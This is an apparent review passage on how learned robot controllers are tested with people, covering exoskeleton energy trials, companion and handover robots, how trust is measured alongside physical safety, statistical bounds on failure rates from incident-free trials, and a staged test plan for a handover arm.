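A trial with simulated people shows how the robot behaves if people act as the programmer assumed. In the simulated search missions, for example, the robot gave false advice largely because the programmed people did the opposite of what it said. Recordings of human motion contain real movements, but a recorded person cannot react to the robot. People who control a simulation with a keyboard, headset or steering wheel make real decisions, but they are in no physical danger. In laboratory contact trials, a person is next to a real robot, usually with a researcher watching. Only long-term use at work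 or at home gives people time to form habits and get careless, and parts time to wear out.

Safety results can change when real people replace simulated drivers. The shielded vehicle that Inala and colleagues tested never crashed with simulated drivers, but it was somewhat less safe than a cautious planner when 18 people drove the other vehicle.

### Twenty studies of learning from feedback

Coroiu and colleagues searched one database for studies from 2020 to 2025 in which people's feedback helped to train a robot. They screened 199 records and kept 20. They included only studies with real participants, so their review can't be used to estimate how common such trials are.

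Ten of the 20 studies had fewer than 25 participants. Five were larger, but even these did not recruit a representative sample of the people who would use the robot. Six studies collected feedback in computer simulations and five in realistic mock-ups, including two that used both.

The most common measures of people's responses were satisfaction and mental workload, with five studies each. Four studies concentrated on robot actions that affect safety, such as collisions. Neither the one study that measured trust nor the one that measured perceived safety was among those four, so readers cannot use the review to check whether people trusted the safer robot more.

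Coroiu and colleagues studied the timing of feedback in a virtual-reality experiment with a humanoid robot that they did not train. The robot used a game engine's standard navigation and stopped when it came within a metre of anyone. Forty-eight people finished the experiment, and the researchers excluded four who gave no feedback. Of the remaining 44, 23 rated the robot whenever they wished and 21 answered prompts. All the participants came from the researchers' institute, and sessions lasted at most 15 minutes.

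Voluntary ratings reflected perceived safety better, by 1.0 on the statistical model's scale (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9), so the effect is probably real but could be small or large.

The researchers also measured physical danger as the inverse of the time until the robot would hit somebody at its current speed. A robot two seconds from a collision scores 0.5, and a robot half a second away scores 2. For each rating, they took the highest score in the preceding five seconds. Voluntary ratings may have reflected this danger better too, but the interval for the difference, −0.01 to 0.35, includes zero.

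Prompted participants did not report more mental workload or spend longer on each rating, and prompted and unprompted ratings reflected people's sense of control about equally well. The argument against prompting workers at the bench is therefore about the quality of the ratings rather than the effort of giving them.

### Learned robots outside the laboratory

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) grades published work by how close it has come to real use. Level 0 is simulation only, Level 1 is limited laboratory conditions, Level 2 is varied laboratory conditions, Level 3 is confined real-world conditions, Level 4 is varied real-world conditions, and Level 5 is a commercial product. Several companies have products that use four-legged walking, but the highest grade among the 12 papers on interaction with people was Level 3.

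They attribute the difference to the difficulty of getting realistic practice with people. A simulator can reproduce a leg on a hard floor much more easily than a person's behaviour. Robots that only share space with people have done better than those that collaborate with them, because pedestrians take no active part in the robot's task and are easier to simulate. One wheeled robot with sensors costing less than $1,000 navigated pedestrian traffic. The grades are approximate, since many papers describe only a single real-world trial.

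Robots have improved considerably since that survey. In *RL-100* (2025), a robot trained partly by reinforcement learning in the real world made fresh juice in a shopping mall for seven hours without failing. It also completed 20 block-pushing trials in the time an expert operating it remotely needed for 17. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with human interventions more than doubled robots' throughput on tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved their failures.

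The longest well-documented home study in that survey tested Dobb-E, a system that learns household tasks from demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 81% of its attempts at 109 tasks in 10 homes over about 30 days. These figures measure how well the robot did its tasks, but not how often it touched anyone or whether the residents would have let it work unsupervised.

*A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* rates the readiness of four approaches for robots that interact physically with people. The least ambitious approach, in which learning only adjusts how an arm yields when a person pushes it, is the closest to industrial use. The survey rates safety filters as moderately ready and notes that some products already use them. The evidence for shared control, in which the robot models the person as a rational partner, comes mostly from simulation and small groups.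 The survey argues that more time alone won't fix this, because a small trial cannot test whether people are rational and consistent.

Baraka, Idrees and colleagues wrote in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025) that physical robots still did a very limited range of tasks and were often accessible only to experts. Experts may have fewer accidents than other workers because they know when to step back.

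### Exoskeletons

An exoskeleton is a robot that a person wears. It pushes on the body at every step, so it tests learned control more directly than a robot that touches someone only briefly. The device and the wearer also adapt to each other.

In *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation*, Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used a method they call SMAT to train two policies in simulation, one for a walker with 26 muscles and one for a hip exoskeleton. The simulated walker first learned to walk and then to carry the device's weight. Next, the device learned when to push while the walker's policy stayed fixed. Finally, both learned together.

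The same group trained a second controller, MARL-Exo, using a far more detailed simulated walker with 304 muscle actuators and varying body sizes and gaits. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control (MARL-Exo)*, Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) rewarded the device mainly for reducing the hip muscles' estimated energy use.

Eight healthy adults aged 18 to 44 tried both controllers in the same session, without individual tuning. They walked on a treadmill at 1.25 m/s for about six minutes per condition while the researchers measured their breathing to calculate energy use:

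| Condition | Energy use (W/kg) | Change from unpowered device | Change from no device |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 3.11 | – | – |
| Device worn, unpowered | 3.51 | – | +13.1% |
| SMAT | 2.83 | −19.7% | −9.1% |
| MARL-Exo | 2.89 | −18.3% | −7.4% |

The comparison with the unpowered device isolates the effect of the control policy. The comparison with no device matters more to a user, who would not choose to wear the 5.94 kg device unpowered. With MARL-Exo, the reduction in energy use compared with no device was not statistically significant (p = 0.24 after correction for multiple comparisons), and two of the eight people used more energy. With SMAT, the reduction was significant, and all eight used less energy. MARL-Exo's more detailed simulation did not lead to a better controller, since six of the eight used less energy with SMAT than with MARL-Exo.

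Both papers report on the same eight people and use the same measurements of them without the device and with it unpowered, so counting the papers as independent confirmations would overstate the evidence.

The trials relied on a torque limit, an emergency stop and a supervising operator for safety, and measured energy use and movement. With MARL-Exo, hip range of motion grew from 44 to 60 degrees, but a treadmill test with healthy adults does not show whether such a large change is safe on stairs or for someone with poor balance. Researchers also tested SMAT outdoors on ramps and stairs, where they checked that its pushes helped the hip move.

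An earlier and more striking result is disputed. Luo and colleagues reported in 2024 that a policy trained entirely in simulation reduced the energy people used to walk by 24.3%. Collins, De Groote and colleagues, in *Experiment-free learning of exoskeleton assistance remains an unsolved problem*, argue that the reported results violate physiological limits on how mechanical power relates to the energy muscles use. Yuan and colleagues took measurements that support the general approach, but they used a different controller, so their measurements can't show whether the earlier figures are right.

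Research with the people who might need such a device most is also at an early stage. In the University of Michigan's *Simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons*, a member of Luo's team said that tests with older adults and people with conditions such as cerebral palsy had only begun.

### Walking and talking with people

Vu and Liu tested their companion robot with people, but compared it with other controllers only in simulation. It succeeded 86% of the time in simulation, compared with 62% for the best alternative. It also spent 2.5 seconds too close to a simulated person, compared with at least 21 seconds for the alternatives. Vu and Liu call this "uncomfortable time", but it doesn't measure how real people felt.

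In the laboratory, ten people aged 20 to 30 walked with the robot while it kept seven different sizes and shapes of space around them. They preferred an ellipse to a circle, and closer settings to more distant ones. They worried about collisions when the space was very small, and that the robot would lose them when it was large. Outdoors, three people walked a 540 m route at up to 1.7 m/s, and the robot stayed within a few centimetres of its intended position on average.

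The robot relied on an electromagnetic sensor that each person wore. When walls or other pedestrians blocked the robot's view, it succeeded 92% of the time with the sensor, 55% with a camera and 39% with a laser scanner. The results therefore apply to a companion robot whose user agrees to wear a sensor, and are weaker evidence of how it treats strangers.

*Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested a learned policy for managing a robot's side of an interaction that included pointing gestures. Success rose from 85.7% with an earlier, hand-built system to 96.0% with the learned policy, and incorrect pointing fell from 28.9% to 13.6%. But people's ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly (p = 0.32). The ratings for the hand-built system came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of participants could have hidden an improvement in ratings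 or produced part of the gain in success.

The search mission by Bhat and colleagues had the opposite result. Trust nearly doubled, but performance did not change significantly. An engineer therefore cannot infer what people think of a robot from its success rate, or the reverse.

### Physical safety and trust in the same trial

The table lists the main trials with people. A dash means that the study's main outcomes did not include that kind of measure.

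| Study and setting | People | Robot | Physical safety | Trust or perceived safety | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumm and colleagues (SARA), recorded motion | 6 | Arm with safety filter | Force and energy, on instruments | – | Other protective methods |
| Inala and colleagues, keyboard simulation | 18 | Vehicle with safety filter | Crashes | – | Cautious planner; no filter |
| Coroiu and colleagues, virtual reality | 44 | Scripted humanoid | Time to collision | Perceived safety | Prompted and voluntary ratings |
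| Tusseyeva and colleagues, laboratory | 48 | Arm, hand-designed control | – | Perceived safety | Four controllers |
| Pandey and colleagues, laboratory | 61 | Wheeled robot, set speeds or remote control | Distance and speed | Perceived safety | Casualties and bystanders |
| Chen and colleagues, laboratory | 20 | Arm, planned with a trust model | – | Trust questionnaire, interventions | Planner that ignored trust |
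| *ContactRL*, laboratory | 12 | Arm, learned policy | Contact force | – | No other method with people |
| Li and colleagues (SAGE), laboratory | 1 with 2 robots | Humanoids, learned policy | Clearance from obstacles | – | No other method on real robots |
| Vu and Liu, laboratory and outdoors | 10 and 3 | Wheeled robot, learned policy | Distance | Preference scores | Seven spaces around the person |
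| Yuan and colleagues, laboratory | 8 | Exoskeleton, learned policy | – | – | Device unpowered; no device |

The trials of physical robots with learned policies mostly measured forces, distances or energy, and none used a trust questionnaire. The trials that measured trust or perceived safety mostly used robots that followed a script, a hand-designed controller or a planner. So the evidence that some learned policies touch people gently comes from different robots than the evidence about what makes people feel safe near a robot.

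The study by Pandey and colleagues comes closest to covering both safety and trust, because they also examined how trust related to how safe people felt. But no learned policy controlled their robot, so the result does not show how people respond to learned motion.

Measuring physical safety and trust in separate trials also hides overtrust. Suppose an update makes the handover arm smoother but slightly more forceful. A force trial would record the added risk, and a questionnaire in another trial might record greater trust. Only a trial that measured both would show workers relying more on an arm that had become more dangerous.

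### What a clean record can prove

In the *ContactRL* trials, no force exceeded the limit in 360 handovers. If each handover independently has the same probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n handovers is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$ p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n} $$

For 360 handovers, this is 0.83%. In a shift of 500 handovers, the clean record is therefore compatible with an average of four violations.

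The handovers were not independent, because 12 people took part in 30 each. If one person's palm is unusually stiff, all 30 of that person's handovers share the added risk. Statisticians describe this with an *intraclass correlation* ρ, which is 0 if handovers with the same person are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m handovers per person, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

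$$ n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} $$

| Correlation ρ | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 0.83% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 12% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

The trial cannot show which row applies, because estimating ρ requires some violations and there were none. The bottom row can fall below 22% only if the trial includes more than 12 people, however many handovers each person does.

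Force readings contain more information than a count of violations. If the limit is 50 newtons, a robot whose highest reading is 10 is more reassuring than one that reaches 49, although neither exceeded the limit. But using gentle contacts to predict rare hard ones assumes that both have the same causes, which is wrong when a sudden movement or a failed sensor causes the hard contact.

For continuous operation, the corresponding bound on the rate of harm after T hours without an event is about 3/T. Seven hours of making juice without a failure gives an upper bound of 0.43 failures per hour, or one every 2.3 hours. To show a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours, a manufacturer would need about three million hours without an event. A robot that works one shift a day runs for about 2,000 hours a year, so a fleet of 100 would need 15 years. A single event would raise the requirement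 to about 4.7 million hours.

Even a robot whose true rate was half the limit would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of completing three million hours without an event.

Trials with people therefore cannot show such a low rate before a robot goes into use. Engineers have to calculate it from the failure rates of sensors, computers and brakes, as Thumm and colleagues did for camera-based tracking. A trial that records work at the bench for a few days could test the assumptions in that calculation, such as how fast hands move and how long a person spends in the arm's path.

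### A minimum test plan

For the handover arm, the following order exposes people only to risks that earlier steps have measured.

1. Run the arm against an instrumented artificial hand, first with the safety filter on and then with it off. Include a hand that rests against the tray, and every type of bracket. It takes about 3,000 runs without a violation to bound the rate at 0.1%, or 17 hours at twenty seconds each. The runs without the filter show how much of the arm's safety comes from the policy, and no person should take part in them.
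2. Move the artificial hand in ways the simulated worker never did. It should reach early, pull back, drop into the arm's path and approach from the side. Some movements should exceed the 2 m/s that the filter assumes, so that the engineer knows what happens when the assumption fails.
3. Introduce sensor faults while the artificial hand is moving. Shift its reported position by 5 cm, delay the images by a tenth of a second, freeze them, and make the sorting robot send a false message. A frozen image deserves the most runs, because the arm may receive no sign that anything is wrong.
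4. Let workers from the factory use the arm with the filter on, and also use a simple scripted arm, in random order. If each person tries both, about 34 people give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in a questionnaire score. Ask them to behave as they normally would, including looking away, but only after the first three steps show that the arm is safe when they do.
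5. Bring the same workers back over several weeks. The casualties in the mock evacuation changed their ratings between two runs, and a single session cannot show whether workers become careless or stop using the arm.

Trials should also test workers' reliance on the arm by having it do some handovers badly, using light plastic copies of the brackets. If every handover is good, a worker who accepts them all may trust the arm appropriately or may have stopped paying attention, and the trial can't show which.

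The results need four separate headings, because a single score would let a gain in one hide a loss in another:

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Harm | Peak force, duration and body part for every contact; near misses; emergency stops |
| Task success | Completed handovers, with those in which the worker had to help counted separately |
| Perceived safety | A validated questionnaire after each session, and ratings that workers can give whenever they wish |
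| Reliance | Offers accepted and refused, separately for handovers the arm does well and badly |

Each heading should include the number of people and the number of handovers, along with the average result and the worst result for any one person. The engineer should write down the pass mark for each outcome before the first trial. After any change to the policy, filter, sensors or gripper, the engineer needs to repeat at least the first three steps, because the earlier results were measured on the robot before the change.
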